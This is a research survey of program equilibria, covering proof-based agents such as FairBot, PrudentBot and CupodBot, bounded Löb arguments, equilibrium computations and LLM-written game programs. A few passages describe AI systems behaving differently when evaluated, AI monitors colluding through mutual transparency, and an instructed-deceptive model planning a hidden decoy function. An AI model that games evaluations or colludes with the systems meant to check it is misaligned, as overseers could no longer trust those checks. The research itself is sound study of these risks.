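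Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a proof that a search fails can be longer than the search's own limit. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate and S would have proved a falsehood, so AntiBot defects. But if S could prove in at most k symbols that the search fails and AntiBot defects, AntiBot would find that proof and the search would succeed. Any proof that the search fails must therefore be longer than k symbols.

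An older question about consistency is connected to how much longer such proofs must be in general. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. They call this question the *bounded consistency problem*.

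FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot because S has no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. If S could derive a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into such a proof. So any proof that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot can be extended by a few lines to show that S has no contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols. If S can prove that FairBot(k) defects within k symbols for all large k, then it can prove its own consistency up to about length k in about k symbols, which would settle the bounded consistency problem.

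### PrudentBot with a single limit

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot(k) and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot because their proof searches fail, so PrudentBot must prove that this search fails before it can cooperate with either of them.

In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it by writing one, PrudentBot(k), which runs the cooperation check and the DefectBot check in S, each with a limit of k symbols. Two of its most important matches remain undecided. The table gives PrudentBot(k)'s move first and applies to all sufficiently large k.

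| PrudentBot(k) against | If the proof of defection against DefectBot fits within k | If it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot(k) | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot(k) | C, C | D, D |

The rows for CooperateBot and DefectBot are the same in both columns, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot and DefectBot never cooperates. In the other two matches, PrudentBot(k) gets 2 if the proof fits and 0 if it doesn't. When the proof doesn't fit, PrudentBot(k) defects against all four opponents, as DefectBot does.

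### Can other limits restore the result?

Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their agents have bounded versions and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold". They gave no proof, and Critch, Dennis and Russell later thought it unclear whether existing results were enough to prove this for every modal agent. The undecided matches don't refute the claim, because PrudentBot(k) runs both of its checks in S, while the original PrudentBot runs its DefectBot check in a stronger theory.

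PrudentBot and FairBot(k) appear to cooperate if PrudentBot still uses the stronger theory to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, even with the same limit k. Let S+1 be S with the added axiom that S is consistent. As in the unbounded case, S+1 has a short proof that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, and this proof covers every k. Applying it to a particular k takes about log k symbols, so it fits within the limit for all large k. The DefectBot check therefore succeeds for all large k, and S can prove that it does. This leaves the same pair of conditions as for two FairBots, so bounded Löb's theorem gives cooperation. The same reasoning works when PrudentBot plays its own copy.

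Duclaux and colleagues don't consider this option, because all the programs in their framework search the same system. They describe a larger limit as the only alternative but don't work out whether it succeeds. Suppose, then, that both checks use S, but the DefectBot check allows proofs of up to K symbols, where K is exponentially larger than k. S can show that FairBot(k) passes this check by considering two cases:

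- **FairBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.** A complete record of its search then proves that FairBot(k) defects, and the record fits within K symbols.
- **FairBot(k) finds such a proof.** S is then inconsistent and proves every sentence, including "FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot", in only slightly more than k symbols.

The check succeeds in both cases. S doesn't have to rule out the second case, so it doesn't have to prove its own consistency. Bounded Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation with both FairBot(k) and a copy of PrudentBot. The program should calculate K from k by a formula, since writing K out in digits could take more than k symbols.

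If this argument is right, the 2014 remark holds for PrudentBot's main results, but the agent needs a great deal of computation. An exhaustive search up to length k already takes exponential time, and the second search's limit, K, is itself exponential in k. A smaller K would be enough if S has shorter proofs of its own consistency up to a given length, which raises the bounded consistency problem again.

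### How large does k have to be?

None of these results determines how large k must be for two copies of FairBot(k) to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for their system but don't calculate it. Part of their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory but doesn't give the proof's length.

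The world-by-world method for modal agents can't supply the number either, because it doesn't track proof lengths. Critch, Dennis and Russell therefore ask for a version of the logic GL that attaches a length to every box. With it, the Haskell program that computes matches could also report how long each agent's search needs to be.

In September 2026, Levine posed the underlying question as an open problem about Löb's theorem. Suppose that S proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of P that depends only on k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard system, would be enough to calculate a sufficient search limit.

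The result Duclaux and colleagues published two months later suggests that the bound is polynomial. In the standard proof of Löb's theorem, the long step is verifying, inside S, the proof obtained so far, and they showed that the length of this verification is at most polynomial. Without explicit constants, though, this doesn't give a usable value of k.

Levine also proposes two smaller problems. The first is to show that a particular formal system proves the comparisons of length on which Critch's theorem relies, and then to calculate a threshold for FairBot(k) in that system. The second is to run the proof search for two specific programs in a weak formal system with increasing limits, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this experiment with longer programs would show how quickly the threshold grows with the length of their code.

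## What do bounded provers do against one another, and which would players choose?

FairBot(k) defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Other programs search for a proof of a different sentence, and it is often hard to tell what two such programs will do against each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell worked out some of these matches and listed three others as open problems. The table shows the programs involved, which all search for proofs of at most k characters.

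| Program | It looks for a proof that | If it finds one | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot(k) | the opponent cooperates | C | D |
| CupodBot(k) | the opponent defects | D | C |
| CIMCIC(k) | if it cooperates, so does the opponent | C | D |
| DIMCID(k) | if it cooperates, the opponent defects | D | C |

CupodBot stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", CIMCIC for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", and DIMCID for "defect if my cooperation implies defection".

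CupodBot(k) reverses FairBot(k) by defecting only after it proves that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. When k is large, it defects against its own copy. Critch, Dennis and Russell report that it reaches mutual cooperation less easily than FairBot(k), although many readers expect the opposite because it never exploits anyone.

CIMCIC follows Slepnev's rule for decision problems, A ↔ □(A → O), with its own cooperation as A and the opponent's cooperation as the good outcome O. Two CIMCICs cooperate when k is large. A short proof that both cooperate could be extended by a few lines to prove each program's implication, which would make both cooperate. Bounded Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists. CIMCIC and FairBot(k) cooperate for the same reason. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's,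 and since that implication is true, the opponent cooperates too.

The three open matches were FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k), CupodBot(k) against CIMCIC(k), and FairBot(k) against DIMCID(k). None of them has an obvious self-fulfilling proof of the kind Löb's theorem provides.

### Swapping the two actions

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that FairBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k), while CupodBot(k) cooperates. They thought the symmetry argument for this wasn't quite valid. In that argument, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot(k)'s code gives CupodBot(k), so the two programs should make opposite moves, and FairBot(k) would be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker. If a formal system expresses defection as the negation of cooperation, for example, a proof about defecting might be a symbol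 longer than the matching proof about cooperating, and only the shorter one might fit within k.

Duclaux and colleagues made the argument valid by choosing a system S that treats the two actions alike. Its axiom about the two action constants leaves open which is 0 and which is 1. Now take any proof in S and swap the two constants in every line:

- The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, so they stay the same.
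- The axiom about the constants turns into the same statement with its two halves in the opposite order, and S includes both versions as axioms.
- The rules of inference work the same way whichever constant appears.
- Every symbol counts as one, so the length doesn't change.

The result is a proof of the swapped sentence. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its swapped version does. This settles the match:

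1. FairBot(k) looks for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k).
2. CupodBot(k) looks for a proof that FairBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k). Swapping the actions in the first sentence, including those in the two programs' code, gives this one.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot(k) would cooperate and CupodBot(k) would defect. This is impossible because FairBot(k) is unexploitable.
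5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot(k) defects and gets 3, while CupodBot(k) cooperates and gets −1.

Step 2 needs some care because sentences refer to programs by their Gödel numbers, and swapping the constants doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use the same number for a program and its mirror image, and name each by combining that number with the two constants, in one order for the program and the opposite order for its mirror image. Swapping the constants then turns the name of FairBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k).

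The result holds for every k, however small, because the argument doesn't require an estimate of proof length. The argument also shows that "CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. CupodBot(k) cooperates because its proof search fails, and FairBot(k) can't prove within k symbols that the search fails.

The argument depends on the symmetry of S. In a system that treats the actions differently, one search might succeed where the other fails. The argument also requires CupodBot(k) to be the exact mirror image of FairBot(k), so it doesn't cover a CupodBot with different code or a different limit. The original conjecture covered a broad class of proof systems, but the new theorem covers only one of them.

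Critch, Dennis and Russell draw a tentative lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then open their records to each other, they may behave like two CupodBots, each defecting because it expects the other to defect. They suggest that an institution adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once it knows that the other side will, before it reveals its inner workings.

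### DIMCID always defects

DIMCID is meant to avoid exploitation by defecting if its cooperation would be met with defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID(k) defects against every program once k is large enough. This contradicts Critch, Dennis and Russell, who set DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an exercise labelled "easy" and wrongly gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

For any opponent X, let p mean "DIMCID(k) defects against X" and q mean "X defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID's rule is then p ↔ □ₖ(¬p → q).

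1. Suppose that p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols.
2. A few more lines turn it into a proof of ¬p → q, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. For large k, the longer proof fits within k symbols.
3. DIMCID(k) finds this proof and defects, so p is true.
4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3 for every large k. Bounded Löb's theorem, which also holds with the smaller limit k/2, then gives p.

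The argument does not depend on X's behaviour. DIMCID acts on the kind of spurious proof that caused problems in proof-based decision theory. The statement "if I cooperate, you will defect" is true only because DIMCID never cooperates. CIMCIC avoids this problem because finding its proof makes it cooperate, which makes the first half of its implication true.

Swapping the actions in CIMCIC gives DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's. DIMCID is a different program, though it looks like CIMCIC's mirror image. DIMDID cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as DIMCID was expected to do in the exercise.

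The theorem also determines what happens when FairBot(k) plays DIMCID(k). DIMCID(k) defects, so "DIMCID(k) cooperates" is false and has no proof. FairBot(k) therefore defects too, and both get 0.

### The match that remains open

The third match, between CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k), has no such solution because the two programs aren't mirror images. Critch, Dennis and Russell could rule out only one outcome, in which CupodBot(k) exploits CIMCIC(k). Duclaux and colleagues show how, for all large k, the other three outcomes depend on what the programs can prove within k symbols.

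| Proofs of at most k symbols | CupodBot(k) | CIMCIC(k) |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC proves that if it cooperates, so does CupodBot | C | C |
| CIMCIC finds no such proof, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects | D | D |
| Neither program finds its proof | C | D |

If either program found its proof, adding a few lines to it would settle the bounded consistency problem, so deciding between these outcomes is at least as hard as that problem.

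If the searches have no length limit, the world-by-world method does give an answer.

| Move | World 0 | World 1 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CupodBot against CIMCIC | D | C | C |
| CIMCIC against CupodBot | C | D | D |

Every boxed formula is true at world 0, so CupodBot defects there and CIMCIC cooperates. These moves falsify the sentence that each program tries to prove, so both searches fail from world 1 onwards. This gives the outcome in the last row of the previous table. The result doesn't settle the match with limited searches, because when a limited search fails, S itself can prove that it fails.

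### Which programs form equilibria

Knowing the outcome of every match makes it possible to treat the choice of a program as an ordinary game and compute its equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues did this for eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k). The other four simulate their opponent in a different match:

- TitForTatBot makes the move that its opponent makes against CooperateBot.
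- DBot makes the opposite of its opponent's move against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot cooperates if its opponent defects against DefectBot and also cooperates with CooperateBot or with an auxiliary program called MirrorBot.

DBot, OBot and EBot come from a tournament held on LessWrong in 2013. The table gives the row program's payoff for all large k.

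| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | CupodBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1* | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
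| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1* | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The starred payoffs depend on the bounded consistency problem. DBot and EBot cooperate with FairBot(k) because FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot. FairBot(k) can predict their cooperation only by proving that its own search against DefectBot fails. The table assumes that this proof doesn't fit within k symbols. If it does fit, both players cooperate in these matches and get 2.

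Each player may choose one program or pick at random among several. The calculation finds 21 extreme equilibria, and every other equilibrium is a mixture of these. The 21 fall into three groups.

| Programs in use | Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, alone or with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
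| DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot(k) with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. FairBot(k) is needed because it deters programs that exploit the other two, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The threat of DefectBot limits CooperateBot's share to two-thirds, as it did in a population of only FairBots and CooperateBots. OBot exploits TitForTatBot, which limits TitForTatBot's share in the same way.

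The partly cooperative equilibrium is more fragile. A player using FairBot(k) against this mixture also averages 3/2, so a few FairBots could enter the population without scoring lower than the programs already there. FairBots would get 2 against one another, while the original programs would average only 5/6 against them.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* had earlier computed the equilibria for nine programs and also found many cooperative ones that the original game lacks.

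### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations to see which equilibrium the programs would reach. They used replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and each program's share of the population grows if its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. All 1,000 simulations, each starting from a random mixture of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation.

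FairBot(k) survived every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955 runs. These three programs all cooperate with one another, so once the others are gone, none has an advantage over the other two.

In another of their 2022 problems, Critch, Dennis and Russell asked when a population containing FairBot(k) evolves until every program in it rewards provable cooperation. That didn't happen in most of these runs. TitForTatBot survived in 985 of them, and it defects against DBot even though a short proof shows that DBot cooperates with it.

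The researchers repeated the simulations with other sets of programs. Two of the additions are "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one, FairBot(k) or CupodBot(k), which it recognizes by its text.

| Set of programs | Runs that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten, with the two trolls | 97.5% |
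| Twelve, with the trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |
| The original eight, if the disputed proofs fit within k | 95.9% |

FairBot's troll helps DefectBot by cooperating with it and defecting against FairBot(k). In most of the failed runs, the population was still defecting at the end of a very long simulation, and FairBot(k) was spreading extremely slowly. Adding CIMCIC restores full cooperation. CIMCIC plays like FairBot(k) against all eight original programs, but the troll cooperates with it because its text is different.

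Such results hold only for the programs in the set. A general proof shows that two copies of FairBot(k) form an equilibrium against any program, but a new program could break the equilibria that include CooperateBot. PrudentBot(k), which Duclaux and colleagues left out of these experiments, is a likely candidate. If the proof it needs about FairBot(k) fits within k, PrudentBot(k) gets 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot(k). It then averages 2⅔ against a mixture of two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third FairBot(k), so this mixture would no longer be an equilibrium.

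The percentages also depend on the starting populations, in which every program in the set has the same expected share, so adding more programs that behave like DefectBot would raise the expected share of defectors. Critch, Dennis and Russell had suggested reducing a program's payoff when it searches for proofs, but the simulations don't do this. Even a small reduction would give CooperateBot an advantage over FairBot(k) in a cooperative population, and CooperateBot could then spread until it was common enough for DefectBot to return by exploiting it.

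### Programs that see each other only in part

All these results assume that each program reads its opponent's full text. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program a *belief*, a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. The opponent's real program determines the belief, but different programs may produce the same belief.

A program applies its usual rule to every candidate on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed *caution* level, such as 0.8. FairBot(k) is no longer guaranteed to be safe under this rule, because its proofs are about the candidates, and the real opponent may be a defector that resembles them.

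Partial information doesn't always make cooperation possible. A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move they want. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each player picks a single program lead to the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game in which each player picks a single move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

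To see why, suppose two programs are in equilibrium but one player's move isn't the best reply to the other's. That player could submit a program that looks the same but makes the best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and make the same move, so the player would gain by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium. Conversely, if two moves form an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those moves are in equilibrium too.

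If the opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's author can make it cooperate on those inputs and defect on all others. The paper compares such programs to AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

To study the cases in between, the researchers measured *transparency* as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. It is 0 if a program learns nothing and 1 if it learns exactly which program it faces. They built beliefs about the opponent in two ways, giving more weight either to programs that behave like the real opponent or to programs with similar code. They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 for the same eight programs.

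The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. With a caution of 1, cooperation needs full transparency, because any less informative belief gives DefectBot some probability, which leaves FairBot(k) too uncertain to cooperate.

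Below the threshold, populations almost always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of transparency when beliefs are based on behaviour. In these ranges, populations keep cycling among four programs, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of matches. The finding that there is a single threshold depends on the assumption about the starred payoffs. If the disputed proofs fit within k, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it is also possible in some separate ranges of low transparency.

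Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that check one another. If each system is tempted to report the other, mutual cooperation means collusion, and greater transparency could make the checks less reliable. The experiments suggest one way this could happen, but they didn't include neural networks, and the thresholds come from eight very simple programs and two particular ways of forming beliefs.

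### Language models as the authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code. For each of 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance.

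In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs played each other for ten rounds. The programs could read each other's current code while playing. Before writing its next program, each copy saw the other's previous code and the results so far. Each run had ten such cycles, and each pairing of instructions had ten runs. The instructions were to maximise the score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. The models also played the Coin Game, in which a player on a grid gets a point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

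Programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The models themselves kept responding to the code they had read. From the second match on, a judge model classed only 9.9% of strategic responses as independent of the opponent's previous program. The programs became simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, settling on variants of tit-for-tat, but generally became more complex in the Coin Game. One model allowed to deceive planned to hide a one-move look-ahead behind a decoy function, but its finished program left the decoy out.

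Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive authors. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over the population.

These experiments don't show that models can reach cooperation in a single play by reading code. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code, as tit-for-tat does. A smaller experiment has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat, which could produce similar figures. None of the programs used formal proofs.

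In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini repeatedly rewrote each player's program after reading the other's. The players quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games but were unstable in a task that required gathering food together on a grid. The programs themselves didn't read each other's code, and the coordination games gave neither player a temptation to defect because both wanted the same outcome.

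## What changes in other games and with more players?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two reciprocating programs to aim for. Other games have several outcomes worth aiming for, and the players may disagree about which is best. With three or more players, some can also make a deal at the expense of the rest.

### Which payoffs programs can sustain

CliqueBot's method works in any finite game, with any number of players. In Tennenholtz's construction, every player submits the same text, which lists a move for each player. If all the texts match, each program makes its listed move. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player as their text specifies. A program may output probabilities instead of a definite move.

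The harshest punishment holds a player to their *minimax value*, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because a player who defects never gets less. Tennenholtz's result is called a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate it in roughly these terms:

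By the folk theorem for program games, a program equilibrium can give the players a combination of payoffs if and only if they could get those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, and no player gets less than their minimax value.

This allows some very unequal equilibria. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a text under which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates with probability 1/3, as long as the texts match. Otherwise both defect. Row averages 2⅔ and Column averages 0. Column can't gain by switching, because Row's program would then defect.

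The theorem does not cover payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market.

| | Column enters | Column stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Row stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If both firms enter with the same probability and choose independently, each can average at most 2 7/9. If a shared coin toss decided which firm enters, each would average 5.

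Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can achieve this in any finite two-player game. Each player's commitment names a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the plans match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome. Neither player can bias the result, because the fractional part is uniformly random as long as the other player's number is. If the plans differ, each player uses their fallback move, chosen to hold the other to the minimax value.

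These theorems show which payoffs are possible but not which ones the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to achieve more than the punishment payoffs, since both players have to name the same plan. Tennenholtz's programs need identical texts, so they are as fragile as CliqueBot. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that none of the more robust designs proposed by then, including FairBot, was enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with any number of players.

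### When both players would accept either of two plans

FairBot's rule extends easily to other games. An agent can aim for a particular outcome and play its part in that outcome if PA proves that the opponent will do the same. Otherwise it plays its move from some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Two agents that aim for the same outcome reach it by the Löbian circle, while two that aim for different outcomes play the equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues point out that such agents turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, because the agents' programmers still have to settle on an outcome.

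For example, suppose Row and Column can each choose plan A, plan B or no plan. If both choose A, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. If both choose B, Row gets 2 and Column gets 3. Otherwise both get 0. Each agent is willing to follow either plan but tries its favourite first:

- **Row** chooses A if PA proves that Column chooses A. Failing that, it chooses B if PA proves that Column chooses B. Otherwise it chooses no plan.
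- **Column** follows the same rule but tries B before A.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | A | B | No plan | No plan |
| Column | B | A | No plan | No plan |

At world 0 every search succeeds, so each agent chooses its favourite plan. At world 1 each switches to the other's favourite, so their choices still don't match. No search succeeds after that, and both get 0 even though each would have accepted either plan. If both agents tried A first, they would choose A at every world. So the search order determines whether they agree and who benefits.

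A shared order doesn't remove the conflict. If both agents look for agreement on A in PA and then on B in PA+1, they settle on A. But if Column's author removes A from its list, the agents settle on B, and Column gets 3 instead of 2. Row's author has the same reason to remove B, and if both authors remove an option, both agents get 0. The second search needs the stronger theory because PA can't prove that the first one fails. If both searches used PA, the agents would fail to agree on B even after Column's author removed A.

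### Bargaining agents

An agent therefore needs a rule for which outcomes to accept. If it accepts the midpoint between its own idea of fairness and its opponent's, the opponent gains by making a more extreme demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, proposed a rule that avoids this. The agent decides which outcome is fair, then accepts any outcome that gives the opponent no more than the fair one would.

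*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives an example in which one player considers payoffs of 12 and 12 fair, while the other favours 11 for the first player and 13 for the second. The first player won't let the second have more than 12, and the second won't let the first have more than 11. If payoffs of 11 and 12 are possible, they are the best that both will accept. Each player then gets what the other considers fair for them, so neither gains by claiming a larger share. In the example they settle for less, 10 and 11, so that each loses something by rejecting the other's proposal.

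To turn this rule into a pair of modal agents, their programmers first agree on a finite list of outcomes, in which each outcome comes before any that is worse for one player and no better for the other. The agents look for a proof in PA that they agree on the first outcome, then for a proof in PA+1 that they agree on the second, and so on. Each agent skips any outcome it considers unfair. The agents also need a shared source of random numbers to agree on lotteries.

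In the game with two plans, Row considers A fair and Column considers B fair. Their list is A, B and a lottery M, which selects A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and neither 20% of the time. M gives each player an average of 2. Row skips B because Column would get 3 from it, and Column skips A because Row would get 3 from it.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
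| Row | A | M | M | M |
| Column | B | B | M | M |

They settle on M, although tossing a fair coin between A and B would be better, giving each player 2.5 on average. The rule allows this loss so that players gain nothing from exaggerated demands.

Generous players cause a different problem. If each player considers fair an outcome that favours the other, several efficient outcomes may be acceptable to both, and the order of the list determines which one they reach. One proposed fix is for each agent to accept only outcomes in which neither player gets more than at that agent's fair point. But if two people dividing a dollar each offer the other all of it, this rule leaves both with nothing.

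The shared list is also a strong assumption, since FairBots can cooperate without any prior agreement between their authors. One suggestion is to give each agent its own long list, drawn at random from the outcomes it accepts and weighted toward those it prefers. Two such agents would probably find a match near the outcome that Yudkowsky's rule selects. This further assumes that different stages of the proof search always lead to different outcomes. A comment on *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* suggests a variant of modal UDT that might satisfy this assumption, but the commenter had not yet tested the variant.

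### Equilibria that coalitions can't break

In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, no single player can gain by switching strategies, and no group can switch together in a way that benefits its members. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation. When modal agents play, FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong equilibrium. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* finds that some games have no strong equilibrium even when modal agents play them. The table shows whether each of four games has one.

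| Game | Ordinary players | Modal agents | Modal agents that can randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching pennies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 10 for exploitation | No | Only with agents of unlimited rank | Not with agents of limited rank |
| Three pirates dividing coins by majority | No | No | No |

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Ordinary players have an equilibrium in which both choose by tossing a coin. Modal agents don't even have an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because each agent's final move is fixed and a suitable opponent can predict it.

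An author can write an agent that beats every modal agent on any given finite list. At each world, it makes the move that would have beaten its opponent at the previous world. Every agent on the list settles on a move by some world N, so the new agent can stop adjusting after that and still win. Players can't prevent this by choosing their agents at random, because some finite list covers 99% of the probability, or any other share below 100%. Each player could therefore get as close as they like to certain victory, whatever the other does, so an equilibrium would require both to win every time, which is impossible. Letting the agents themselves toss coins restores the original equilibrium.

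The third game pays 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two PrudentBots get 2 each, but the players would average 5 if a fair coin decided who exploits whom. Modal agents can arrange this without a shared coin. Row's author tosses a coin to choose between two agents, and Column's author does the same:

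- Row's agents differ in their move at world 0. One cooperates there and the other defects.
- Column's agents respond to that move. One copies it and the other reverses it.
- Whichever agent Row's author chose then makes the opposite of the move it can prove in PA+1 that Column's agent makes.

One player always exploits the other, and each is equally likely to get the 10. As in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues, the result depends on both random choices.

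This pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium, because both of Row's agents cooperate with DefectBot, so Column could submit DefectBot and get 10 every time. The post fixes this by using an infinite series of agents of increasing rank, each of which also checks how the opponent plays against earlier agents in the series. Each player then averages 5, and neither can gain by switching. The post also proves that if the agents' rank is limited, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2. It leaves open whether every game has an efficient Nash equilibrium for modal agents that can randomise.

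### Three FairBots

The Löbian circle extends easily to three programs. Suppose each FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that both of the others cooperate. Let Aᵢ be the sentence "program i cooperates", and let E be A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃.

1. A proof of E gives a proof of any two of its parts, so PA proves □E → □(A₂ ∧ A₃), and likewise for the other two pairs.
2. By the first FairBot's rule, PA proves □(A₂ ∧ A₃) → A₁. The other rules give A₂ and A₃ in the same way.
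3. PA therefore proves □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E, so all three cooperate.

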